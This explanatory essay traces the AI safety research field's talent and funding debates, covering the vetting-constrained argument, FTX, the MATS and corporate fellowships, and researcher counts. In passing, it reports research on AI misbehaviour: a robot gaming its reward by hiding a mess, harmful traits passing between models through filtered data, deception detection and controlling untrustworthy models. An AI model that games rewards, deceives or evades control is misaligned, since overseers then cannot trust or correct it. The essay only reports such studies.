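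This explanation is plausible, but it can account for any number of rejections, since an employer can always say that an applicant lacked the right combination. It would be easier to test if an organisation described the person it needed in advance and then hired everyone who fitted. One commenter on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* suggested something close to this, along with publishing the number of applicants for each junior post. The commenter thought that organisations would take almost anyone fit to lead a research group, but had far more able junior applicants than they could manage. Another thought the organisations lacked the capacity to use talent, rather than talent itself.

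The revised advice was milder than Todd's in 2015. People suited to one of the specific needs should try to fill it, with a backup plan. Others could earn to give or build skills elsewhere, and both were still good ways to help. 80,000 Hours also reported that some posts that would have been hard to fill two years earlier now attracted so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart.

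New organisations could take on these people if the established ones can't. The post *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) asked why this was not happening, when effective altruism had billions of dollars and a surplus of able people looking for work. It estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations were ready to grow, and suggested that grantmakers might not have time to assess them. One new project had approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly and postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays.

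A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build the movement, replied that the fund had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time assessing them. It had funded about a quarter of them, and about half were clearly too weak. A year later it was still getting only about a dozen applications per round. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought the theory was partly right, but that the easiest grants had already been made and the remaining applicants often had a vague idea and needed help to clarify it or find a team. Another commenter on *EA is vetting-constrained* thought that AI alignment projects in particular were held up because grantmakers did not know the field well enough and had to consult a small number of senior experts.

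If these replies are right, hiring more people to read applications would have achieved little in 2019. The movement needed people who could judge a project and help its founders improve it, and many of them were already busy with research.

### FTX: a sudden rise and fall in funding

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who had earned to give as a quantitative trader before founding the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with his colleagues. They hoped to give away at least $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including through AI safety, and by the end of June the fund had committed about $130 million. To get around the shortage of grantmakers, they gave more than a hundred outsiders budgets from which to recommend grants. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

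If a lack of money had been holding back AI safety before 2022, the new grants should have led to research that would not otherwise have happened, and many projects should have closed when the money disappeared. If the limit had been a shortage of able people, most of the extra money would have gone to higher pay or weaker projects, and losing it would have done little harm to research. The fund existed for only about nine months, too short a time to see much effect on research quality. It showed that a donor could commit a great deal of money quickly by letting more people make the decisions. This supports the vetting theory, although grants made quickly may also be made carelessly.

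The period after the collapse gives better evidence that money mattered. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals working on AI safety, told donors it was unusually short of money. If people had been the only limit, good applications would not have been waiting for funds. But according to Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a post by Asya Bergal that year also described the fund's managers as seriously short of time. Applicants that year could therefore have been waiting because the fund lacked money or because its managers lacked time.

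The effect of FTX's collapse is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and many more people became interested in AI safety. With more applicants and less money, funding would look like the bottleneck in 2023 even if people had been the bottleneck two years earlier.

### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

Zurek estimates that by 2026 Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, probably provided well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety. Various constraints prevent it from funding entire categories of projects, so a project in one of those categories may be short of money even when donors in general have plenty. More funders would help such a project even if total spending stayed the same.

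Zurek also cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, and that they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $300 million a year, each would be responsible for an average of $5 million to $10 million. Hazell says the teams are so busy that they often miss promising opportunities. Jake Mendel, who works at Coefficient Giving, says that when his team isn't doing something people want, a likely reason is that it hasn't had time to think about it. The vetting theory has stronger support than it had in 2019 because grantmakers themselves now report the problem, though most of the evidence comes from a single funder.

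Much more money may be coming, because Anthropic's founders and many of its staff have pledged to give away large parts of their shares. They could sell these shares if the company listed on a stock exchange. In spring 2026, a prediction market that Zurek cites put the chance of a listing by the end of March 2027 at 84 per cent. Zurek expects a listing to bring in far more money than the field is ready to manage, though how much of it would go to AI safety is unknown.

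If money is the limit, good projects that grantmakers have already assessed but cannot afford should start soon after the new donations arrive. If grantmakers are the limit, the money will pile up in donors' accounts or go in very large grants to a few well-known organisations. If capable researchers are the limit, salaries will rise and the same people will move between employers, but little extra research will get done. To tell these apart, someone would have to record now which projects are waiting, and for what.

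A shortage of grantmakers may be quicker to fix than a shortage of researchers. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the same time. Hazell joined Coefficient Giving soon after finishing graduate school, and Mendel says even junior grantmakers can help develop its strategy. But Zurek notes that 80,000 Hours advises people to become experts in a field before making grants in it, and critics complain that some people who fund AI policy work have hardly any experience of it. A grantmaker who spoke to Zurek defended hiring young people, saying that experienced people are usually more valuable in their current jobs. A senior researcher who starts assessing proposals full-time has to give up most of their own research.

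## From 2018: fellowships under a mentor, how they train researchers and what their results show

While effective altruists argued about whether they lacked people or money, fellowships were becoming an established way to train AI safety researchers. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term programme in which a newcomer does a research project supervised by an experienced researcher, called a mentor. AI Safety Camp, a similar but earlier programme in which small teams work on a problem together, first ran in 2018. MATS, now the largest fellowship, took its first participants in the winter of 2021–22. By 2026 fellowships were the default way for researchers to enter the field, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

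### From proofs to experiments

MIRI taught logic because no existing machine could show how a self-improving agent would behave. In 2016 the four advisers in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano) and two colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which instead described failures that researchers could study in ordinary machine learning, such as a cleaning robot that earns its reward by covering up a mess instead of removing it. Large language models then gave students something to experiment on. A student can download one, change its training and see whether its behaviour changes.

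In one project, fellows at Anthropic had a language model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. They trained a second model on those numbers, and it developed the same preference, although the data contained no references to owls. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even when the researchers filtered the data rigorously. Anthropic reports that the effect occurs only when both models share a base model.

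The experiment requires programming skill, computing power and a good idea about what to compare, but no knowledge of Löb's theorem. Other researchers can repeat it, whereas Open Philanthropy struggled to find people who could judge MIRI's theories.

The drawback of experiments is that they test only current models. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that language models understood human values in an important sense, contrary to expectations. But he thought this good news might not last, because later systems could still develop coherent long-term goals of their own. If they do, some of what fellows learn from current models will no longer apply.

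### The newcomer's path

The post *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* arranges the programmes in a grid by how prepared an applicant should be. Its author used the AI model Claude to fill in the grid and accepts that the placements are debatable. A common route starts with an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, whose students read about the main risks and research methods and discuss them in groups, and continues with ARENA, a technical bootcamp in London. ARENA's participants spend several weeks writing code and learn to build neural networks, look inside them and test what they do.

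Newcomers then take on a first project. *AI Safety Camp 11* ran online for three months from January 2026, with teams working on projects the organisers had already chosen. Some of these were not research, and one team planned a YouTube channel. SPAR, which matches newcomers with mentors for part-time remote projects, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One aimed to find signs of deception inside a model and stop the harmful action before it happens.

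The last step is a full-time fellowship, such as MATS, Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Larkin (2026) writes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that most programmes for outsiders do not require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. But the host of The Cognitive Revolution said that MATS applicants need some tangible research output in practice. A first project is therefore close to an entry requirement, and a person who cannot afford to work unpaid in the evenings may never do one.

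Someone who goes through a bootcamp, AI Safety Camp, MATS and a four-month extension spends about a year in programmes, plus months of waiting between application rounds. That is far less than Yudkowsky's ten years, but fellows only need to be able to carry out a project with help.

### How MATS works, step by step

The most detailed account of admission is MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, an unsigned analysis hosted outside the programme's main website. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. They described their background, experience and motivation, and chose among tracks such as empirical research, theory and technical governance. MATS then used a language model to remove those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.

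A language model also scored the remaining applications against written criteria. For the empirical track, the formula was

score = 0.50 R + 0.35 T + 0.15 S,

where R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. MATS reduced R if an applicant's experience was only loosely related to the projects they wanted. Machine-learning engineering made up half of T, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent. Mathematics therefore counted for

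0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07,

or 7 per cent of the total. Muehlhauser's procedure of 2012 had started with it.

The 600 or so applicants with the highest central scores went on to the mentors. Each applicant chose particular "streams", each led by one mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors reviewed the applications, often set a test or held an interview, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS used these rankings to make about 120 offers and put lower-ranked applicants on a waiting list. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's page for a grantmaking stream, lists judgement, clear communication and initiative, as well as knowledge of the subject, as qualities sought in applicants.

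After being accepted, the fellow chooses a project with the mentor and writes a research plan. In it, the fellow has to explain which danger the work addresses, how a good result would reduce it, and what they will do first. The fellow and mentor then usually meet every week to discuss results and decide what to try next. A research manager on MATS's staff helps with planning and with problems that don't need the mentor's expertise.

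*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 20 mentors supervised 63 participants that winter, or about three each. The summer 2026 cohort had around 100 mentors for 120 fellows. MATS has therefore added mentors faster than places, though the attention per fellow has probably not tripled, because mentors who share a stream also share its fellows. For the 2023–24 cohort, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour on the advice of its alumni.

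The main phase of MATS lasted ten weeks in 2024, and fellows could apply for a four-month extension. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports 36 participants, up from 26 in the previous extension. Three-quarters of them published a paper, a forum post or a body of code. Conferences accepted 57 per cent of those results, which would mean about 43 per cent of participants had conference work if each had one result. *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, an announcement from the smaller fellowship Pivotal, reports that about 70 per cent of its recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. Many fellows evidently need more than one summer to finish a piece of research.

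### The companies' own programmes

Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot of its own in April. Their terms are similar.

| | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months, several cohorts a year | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| Pay | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | Monthly stipend |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Compute support and API credits |
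| Access to models | Mainly open models and public interfaces | No access to internal systems |
| Place | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK or Canada | Berkeley or remote |
| Expected result | Public output, such as a paper | Paper, benchmark or dataset |

At Anthropic's rates, each fellow costs about $65,000 in stipend and up to $60,000 in computing over 17 weeks, not counting the mentor's time. In its notice for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic asks for fluent Python and full-time availability, and lists technical assessments, interviews, a reference check and a discussion of research as steps in selection. The company does not sponsor visas for fellows, so people without the right to work in one of the three countries cannot take part. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, handles applications for Anthropic and provides workspace for both programmes.

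Anthropic's reported results for its fellows fell during 2026. In January it said that over 80 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40 per cent had received full-time offers. By July it attributed the 80 per cent to "one of our earlier cohorts" in the same notice, as reproduced in University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. By November it reported that over 65 per cent of all fellows had published work and over 35 per cent of those from past cohorts had joined its staff. The fall need not mean that fellows got worse, because recent fellows have had less time to publish and the November figure counts hires rather than offers. But the January figures came from small early cohorts, and a programme several times the size should not be expected to match them.

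For the company, the fellowship is also a four-month job trial, which many employers in the field say they want. Some of its fellows don't work on safety. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reported that in May the programme had separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for the performance of machine-learning systems. Anthropic also runs fellowships for scientists and philosophers who help Claude reason better. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reported that these pay $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. They require a doctorate or similar experience, so the higher pay is partly for seniority. Including them in a count of Anthropic fellows would overstate how many people the company trains in safety.

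### The subjects on offer

Fellows mostly choose from projects that mentors propose, so the lists of projects show what newcomers learn. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and streams of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with its research themes. Garg, who had been applying for such fellowships, treats each project as a bet by senior researchers on what new researchers should be able to do. Garg first discusses mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's answers by finding out what its internal parts compute.

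Interpretability suits a short fellowship because a fellow can study a small open model without a company's permission, and a modest result can still be enough for a paper. Anthropic's mentors also offer projects on security, the welfare of AI systems, supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, keeping an untrustworthy model under control, and building misbehaving models to study.

The lists go well beyond experiments. MATS's *Stream overview* for winter 2026 includes theory, policy, forecasting, biosecurity and founding organisations, and one SPAR project compares how synthetic DNA orders are screened with rules in other fields. The mathematics that MIRI taught continues mainly in theory streams and in specialised programmes such as Iliad.

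In Garg's count, a project can have several themes (SPAR's project on deception has three), so the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent. A part-time SPAR project also counts the same as a full-time MATS stream with several fellows, so the count is a better measure of what mentors offer than of how many hours of training each subject receives.

### Whether a mentor can teach research taste

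The fellowships supply the supervision that MIRI's recruits had lacked, and they teach research taste essentially by apprenticeship. At Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas, and the fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. Each week the fellow proposes the next experiment, and the mentor explains why another would be more informative. Over time, the fellow needs less correction.

A ten-week programme with one meeting a week allows ten such corrections, and a four-month extension adds about 17 more. Most concern whether an experiment was well designed, because experimental results arrive quickly. It may take years to find out whether the question was worth asking. Until then, the fellow can learn only to predict the mentor's opinion. That is valuable if the mentor has good taste, but a fellow can pick up the mentor's mistakes just as easily.

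Someone at MATS admitted a related limit in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, which is about a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines. This writer thought MATS was far from the ideal place to train "Connectors", its term for people who start new lines of research. Connectors often take years to develop, the writer said, and the ideal programme for them would last 12 to 24 months. MATS also picks people who fit a mentor's existing agenda. Critics add that short fellowships favour easy problems. Kidd's interviewer reported that employers had mostly wanted "Iterators", who develop an existing agenda through experiments, although this was beginning to change. A fellowship can therefore train the researchers employers want but do little to develop the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

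MATS does at least test applicants for taste. About 394 of them took a test built around an imaginary research problem with nanobots, according to *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*. When an applicant whom a mentor later ranked was compared with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Applicants who cheated scored high, but mentors rarely ranked them. Applicants take the test before the programme, so their scores don't measure the effect of its teaching. MATS could learn more about that by giving a similar test at the end of the programme, both to fellows and to applicants who had the same first scores but did not get in.

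### The numbers, and how far they hold up

Zurek found, in research she had not yet published in spring 2026, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS is not quite so selective. For summer 2026 it made

120 / 2,200 ≈ 5.5 per cent

of its applicants an offer. Zurek also expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish fellowships in 2026. If programmes with 2,000 places all accepted 3 per cent, they would receive about 67,000 applications, but nothing like that many people. Suppose each applicant applied to ten programmes. There would then be about 6,700 applicants, and 30 per cent of them would get a place. A low acceptance rate at each programme is compatible with a fair chance of getting into one of them. Some fellows also attend two programmes, so the number of trained people is lower than the number of completed fellowships.

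Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Either the reviewers think the remaining applicants are not good enough, or they have too little time to identify the strong ones. Zurek notes that a few programmes receive thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers very little time for each.

In early 2026 the host of The Cognitive Revolution said MATS had 446 alumni. MATS's reports make this plausible. The 72 people who answered its 2024 survey were 46 per cent of the alumni of the first four programmes, which implies about 157 alumni. The fifth programme had 63 participants. To reach 446, the next three programmes would have to add 226, or about 75 each.

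The best-known claim is that about 80 per cent of MATS's alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a similar survey result, with 78 per cent of respondents describing their work as alignment research. This total includes the 49 per cent of respondents who were working or interning on alignment or control and the 29 per cent who were independent researchers, some of whom may have been living on short grants. Only 1.4 per cent of respondents worked on AI capabilities.

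More than half of the alumni did not answer, though. If none of them worked in AI safety, the true share was

0.46 × 78 ≈ 36 per cent,

and if all of them did, it was about 90 per cent. If half did, it was about 63 per cent. People who have left a field are less likely to fill in its surveys, so the true share was probably below 78 per cent. The 2024 extension report suggests how much the definition matters. Within five months of MATS, 61 per cent of its participants worked full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent did some work related to it. "About 80 per cent" fits only if the second group counts.

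A later survey doesn't settle the question, because the analysis of it contradicts itself. MATS collected answers from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025. In the text of the unsigned analysis, the share of alumni at AI safety organisations is 50 to 80 per cent or more, but in its table the share is 83 to 100 per cent in every cohort. The table also puts all 18 respondents from the most recent cohort at a leading AI company and 94 per cent of them at an AI safety organisation, so either the two categories overlap heavily or one of the columns is wrong.

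There is less evidence for other fellowships. Zurek mentions an estimate by Chris Clay, also around 80 per cent, for alumni of several programmes, but Clay judged by eye what counted as working in AI safety and warned against relying on the figure. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni but leaves it to others to work out what share are still in the field after one, two or three years. Zurek suspects that short or remote programmes keep fewer people than MATS does.

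MATS also reports that 10 per cent of the same alumni founded AI safety organisations. With roughly 300 alumni by the end of 2024, that would be about 30 people but fewer organisations, since founders often work in pairs or threes. The organisations include Timaeus and Apollo Research, the best known, which tests AI models for deception. Founders have an outsized effect because each can create jobs and mentors for other people, but an organisation may also fail, or hire people who would have done equally good work elsewhere.

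### How much is selection?

Some of the alumni's success presumably reflects whom MATS admits, and its data give a rough measure of how well it chooses. When a mentor ranked one applicant to the empirical track and no mentor ranked another, the ranked applicant had the higher central score 82 per cent of the time. This figure makes the score look better than it is, because most low scorers never reached a mentor. Among applicants who did reach one, the figure was 68 per cent.

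The link with later performance is weaker. Mentors rate their fellows on skill in the field, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses the applications to predict these ratings, and its predictions account for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in three successive cohorts. (The text gives the figure as less than 25 per cent, which is true of only one cohort.) Even these figures may be too high, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows, and a formula with several inputs will fit some of the noise in a small group. According to the analysis, ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

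Mentors rate only the people MATS accepted, so their ratings don't show that selection matters little and training explains the rest. *Difficulties in evaluating the predictive validity of selection tests* describes this problem in university admissions, where the outcome is known only for those who got in. Suppose every applicant with a score below 80 would do badly and everyone above 90 would do well. If MATS admits only people above 90, the score will appear useless among fellows, even though it kept out everyone who would have done badly. The unexplained part of the ratings also includes luck, the difficulty of the project, and how generously the mentor rates.

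Results for 14 applicants for summer 2026 weakly suggest that training helps. These applicants had failed the central stage but were taking part in a separate process run by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Mentors ranked 57 per cent of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had passed the central stage in the normal way. Nanda's training may have improved his applicants, or he may have spotted ability that the formula missed. He also did most of the ranking himself, so this is weak evidence for either explanation.

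Alumni credit MATS with more than teaching. In the 2025 survey, 32 said it had improved their research or technical skill, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 mentioned professional contacts and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. If the number of jobs is fixed, a better résumé only moves its owner ahead of someone else. The field gains only if employers would otherwise have left the post empty or filled it with someone worse. Contacts and references can help employers avoid both outcomes by making it easier to judge whom to trust, but the field still gains less than the alumnus does.

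### MATS's estimate, and a better test

MATS has tried to estimate what difference it made by asking participants and alumni. It asked the 2023–24 participants what they would have done that winter without the programme. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that in the 2024 alumni survey, 10 per cent said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. Eight per cent said it had made their publication much better. One respondent said that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS".

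These answers are more informative than a count of alumni with jobs, and the percentages are modest enough to be believable. But alumni can't observe what they would have done without MATS, so they may give it too much credit out of gratitude or too little out of confidence in themselves. The survey also doesn't measure effects on other people, such as the applicant who would otherwise have taken the place.

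A programme can have a high share of alumni in AI safety and still have little impact. One programme might admit only strongly committed people, of whom 75 per cent would have entered the field anyway and 80 per cent do so after the programme. It adds 5 people per hundred. Another might admit able people who have barely heard of AI safety, of whom 20 per cent would have entered the field anyway and 50 per cent do so after the programme. It adds 30 per hundred, even though a smaller share of its alumni enter the field. Zurek makes a similar point about fellows who are less committed when they arrive.

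The fairest comparison with rejected applicants would use those who only just missed a place. MATS already has such a group, because mentors rank more people than they can take and some stay on the waiting list. Someone could check where the last 30 people who got in and the first 30 who didn't were working two years later. If, hypothetically, 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second worked in AI safety, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points.

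One cohort would be too small. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 23 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Five cohorts, with 150 people in each group, would cut the margin to about 10 points. Researchers would also need to judge the work itself, since two people with the same job title may do work of very different value. For instance, reviewers could read papers without knowing who had attended.

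The comparison would describe people near the cut-off, who may gain more or less from a mentor than the strongest fellows do. Many applicants who narrowly miss out would join another fellowship, so the comparison would understate how useful MATS would be if it were the only one. The two groups might also differ slightly, since mentors preferred one to the other. MATS could remove this difference by choosing at random among the applicants its mentors find hardest to separate. Ranking them is mostly guesswork, according to its own analysis, so choosing at random would hardly worsen its selection.

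## From 2022: the doubt that more researchers would make AI safer

By 2022 people were entering AI safety faster than ever, and some of those who had worked on it longest doubted that this was helping. Yudkowsky, who had originally asked for such researchers, was the harshest of them. The doubters disagreed about what was wrong, so their arguments imply different remedies.

### How many people work on AI safety

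McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, estimated that 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 300 of them in technical research and 100 in policy and other non-technical work. In the same period, Benjamin Todd estimated that there were 100 technical researchers, based on about ten groups of about ten people each, up from about 30 in 2017. A later reworking of McAleese's data gave an average estimate of 267 technical researchers, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 110 and 552. In March 2023, Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, also used a figure of 300 and compared it with perhaps 100,000 people working on AI capabilities.

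McAleese repeated the count in September 2025 and arrived at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, or 1,100 in all. He used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time workers each had. On these figures, the whole field grew by about 40 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, and the technical part by about 26 per cent.

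McAleese's total is open to doubt. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do such work without using the label. The same researcher put the Center's technical staff at 18, where McAleese had 10. McAleese listed 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but one of its members thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40.

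The fivefold growth in non-technical work is especially doubtful. McAleese counted only about 100 people in such work in 2022, but 294 of the 489 people on his 2025 list are at organisations founded by the end of 2022. Some of these organisations have grown, but he probably also searched more widely the second time. Still, nobody disputes that the field has grown a great deal. If Weronika Zurek is right that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026, that will be about twice as many people as McAleese found in the whole field in 2025.

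The 2025 list also gives a rough idea of what the growth paid for. About 100 of the 620 people then active in technical work were at three organisations that test AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour: the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. McAleese dates all three to 2023. Another 120 or so were at organisations he classed under interpretability. Only eight were at organisations devoted to agent foundations, the research MIRI had trained people for. (He gave each organisation a single subject, so all 40 people he counted at Anthropic went under interpretability, whatever they actually worked on.)

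By 2025, many more people could examine an AI system and report what was wrong with it. It is harder to say whether anyone was closer to knowing how to make a much more capable system safe, and the number of researchers does not measure that.

### What a billion dollars would buy

In 2006 Yudkowsky predicted that a sudden hundred million dollars for Friendly AI would produce a mess of false solutions. He made the same prediction about a billion dollars in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published in June 2022, which gives a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In the edition on MIRI's website, he writes that the money would produce "mostly noise" and drown out what little progress people were making elsewhere.

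He gave two reasons. He thought almost everyone in AI safety had chosen a problem on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, because they would probably fail at a harder one. He also thought the field had no way to recognise real progress.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each to work on alignment. He thought such people had usually made their names in fields with quick feedback on whether a result was good, and might not do as well without it. They would not know where the real difficulties were, and could not tell good work from bad. Neither could their funders, unless Yudkowsky evaluated the work for them, which he said he no longer had the stamina to do. He conceded that very talented people who were genuinely interested and had done their reading, especially those in their twenties, had a better chance than someone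 picked at random. He had somewhat more hope for large prizes, which a funder would pay only after somebody had done good work.

He wrote that he had tried very hard to train a replacement before his health got worse, and that after 21 years he was still the only person who could have written the list. He believed that noticing such dangers unprompted was a distinct ability, and he did not know how to teach it. He still thought more researchers could help in principle. In the better worlds he imagined, half of the people going into string theory had gone into alignment instead and made real progress.

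An invented example shows how much the argument depends on how well reviewers judge projects. Suppose 5 of every 100 projects are sound, meaning they make real progress, and reviewers approve 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. They approve 4 sound projects and 19 unsound ones, so about 17 per cent of the approved projects are sound. With ten times as many projects, they approve 40 sound ones and 190 unsound ones, which means ten times the progress if each sound project adds to the total. But a company that has to rely entirely on one approved method still has a 17 per cent chance of picking a sound one. If the reviewers learned to approve only 5 per cent of the unsound projects, that chance would rise to about 46 per cent, even with no new researchers.

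Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's first workshop and later reviewed its research for Open Philanthropy, answered within the month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accepted much of the complaint, agreeing that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, that people drifted towards whatever was most tractable, and that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the problems that mattered most.

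Yudkowsky often argued that people would have to align the first dangerously powerful AI correctly at the first attempt. Christiano accepted that, but argued that researchers could still learn from experiments and failures beforehand. They could build small models of the failures they feared and try to fix them. They also had standards for understanding the inside of a neural network that nobody could yet meet, and meeting one would be visible progress. He also argued that in almost every kind of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. He made this argument about people checking research by AI systems, but if he is right, people can also check each other's research.

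Christiano thought the list reflected its writer's particular interests more than any rare ability, and so disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim that no one else could have written it. A report by Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, described at least ten difficulties of the same kind, about half of which overlapped with Yudkowsky's. Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was judging the difficulty of alignment largely by his own failure to solve it. Society had put very little effort into the problem, Christiano argued, and MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems established fields routinely solve. On that view, the earlier disappointments are weak evidence about what a larger and more ordinary research field could do.

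Christiano's argument is stronger where an experiment can fail. Researchers can test a method for detecting deception in a model by checking whether it finds deception they planted there, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. It is much harder to check whether the planted deception resembles what a far more capable system would do. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's reviewers could find a gap in a proof in MIRI's papers but missed the promise of the work that led to logical induction.

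Christiano conceded that experience would not force companies to solve alignment, since they could probably build valuable AI products without doing so. Some of the largest questions would therefore depend on careful reasoning instead of trial and error. He thought this made the institutional problem much harder but affected the scientific one less.

### Research that has to happen in order

Soares's doubt applies even if every recruit is excellent and everyone can recognise good work. He argued in 2022 that alignment researchers were still inventing a framework and did not yet know how to approach the problem. If somebody gets past that stage, he wrote, the field can probably use an enormous amount of engineering talent at once to build on the foundations and gradually improve the methods. Until then, the scarce resource is serial time, meaning years in which each piece of work can build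 on the one before.

Suppose a task includes *S* years of steps that people can only take in order, plus *P* person-years of work that they can divide among *n* researchers. If they finish the ordered steps first, the whole task takes

T = S + P/n

years. Let *S* be 8 and *P* be 192. (These numbers are invented too.) With 48 researchers the task takes 12 years, with 96 it takes 10, and with 192 it takes 9. The first doubling saves two years and the second saves one, and no number of researchers gets it below 8. If dangerous AI is ten years away, 96 people are enough. If it is seven years away, a million are not.

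In this example, training more people in the last few years before the deadline helps only with the work they can divide. Starting the ordered steps earlier, as Yudkowsky wanted in 2006, would have been better. A programme might also do more good by finding a few people who can speed up the ordered steps, perhaps the ones MATS calls Connectors, than by adding many who can't.

In Soares's model, the eight years of serial work are fixed, but some steps that look serial are really searches, which more people can shorten. Suppose progress depends on an idea that a single researcher would take eight years on average to find. If the chance of finding it is the same every month and four people search independently, one of them will find it after two years on average. Adding people does not shorten the time it takes someone to learn enough to understand the idea, or the time it takes to run an experiment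 whose design depends on the last result.

How much work people can divide also depends on their tools. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and combining it. If the technology is scarcer, recruiting adds nothing until someone improves it. Epoch AI's example is a system of many AI agents working together on one project, but a shared library of experiments or a good research manager can serve the same purpose for people. The serial objection is therefore more a reason to find out which steps are holding up the rest than a reason to oppose growth. Nobody knows the values of *S* and *P* for alignment, and people who think it needs a new theory will put *S* much higher than people who expect to improve existing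 methods gradually.

### Why newcomers choose the easier problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had hoped the field would settle on the right questions and then speed up. By the end of 2024 he had given up that hope. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

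Wentworth explains this mainly by who stays in the field. For example, two graduates might enter through a programme such as MATS. One spends a few months on how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is so hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy. The other works on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks the second graduate has made no progress on any problem that matters for humanity's survival, but a funder can see a result much more easily than its effect on humanity's chances.

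A field can shift toward easier problems without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical example, 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easier ones, and each year 60 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second leave. After three years, about 3 of the first group and 36 of the second remain. Doubling the intake would give about 6 and 73, which leaves the proportions unchanged. To change them, someone would have to pay people to keep working on hard problems even without results, much as Yudkowsky had proposed with his multi-year grants for people without a track record.

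Wentworth also thinks that individual researchers avoid the hard part of the problem. A newcomer glimpses the central difficulty, sees nowhere to start, and turns to a simpler version. She finds a reason for this afterwards, for example that the simpler version will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. If someone argues her out of that reason, she finds another. The people he had seen avoid this were mostly physicists, who tended to see places to start as soon as they understood the problem.

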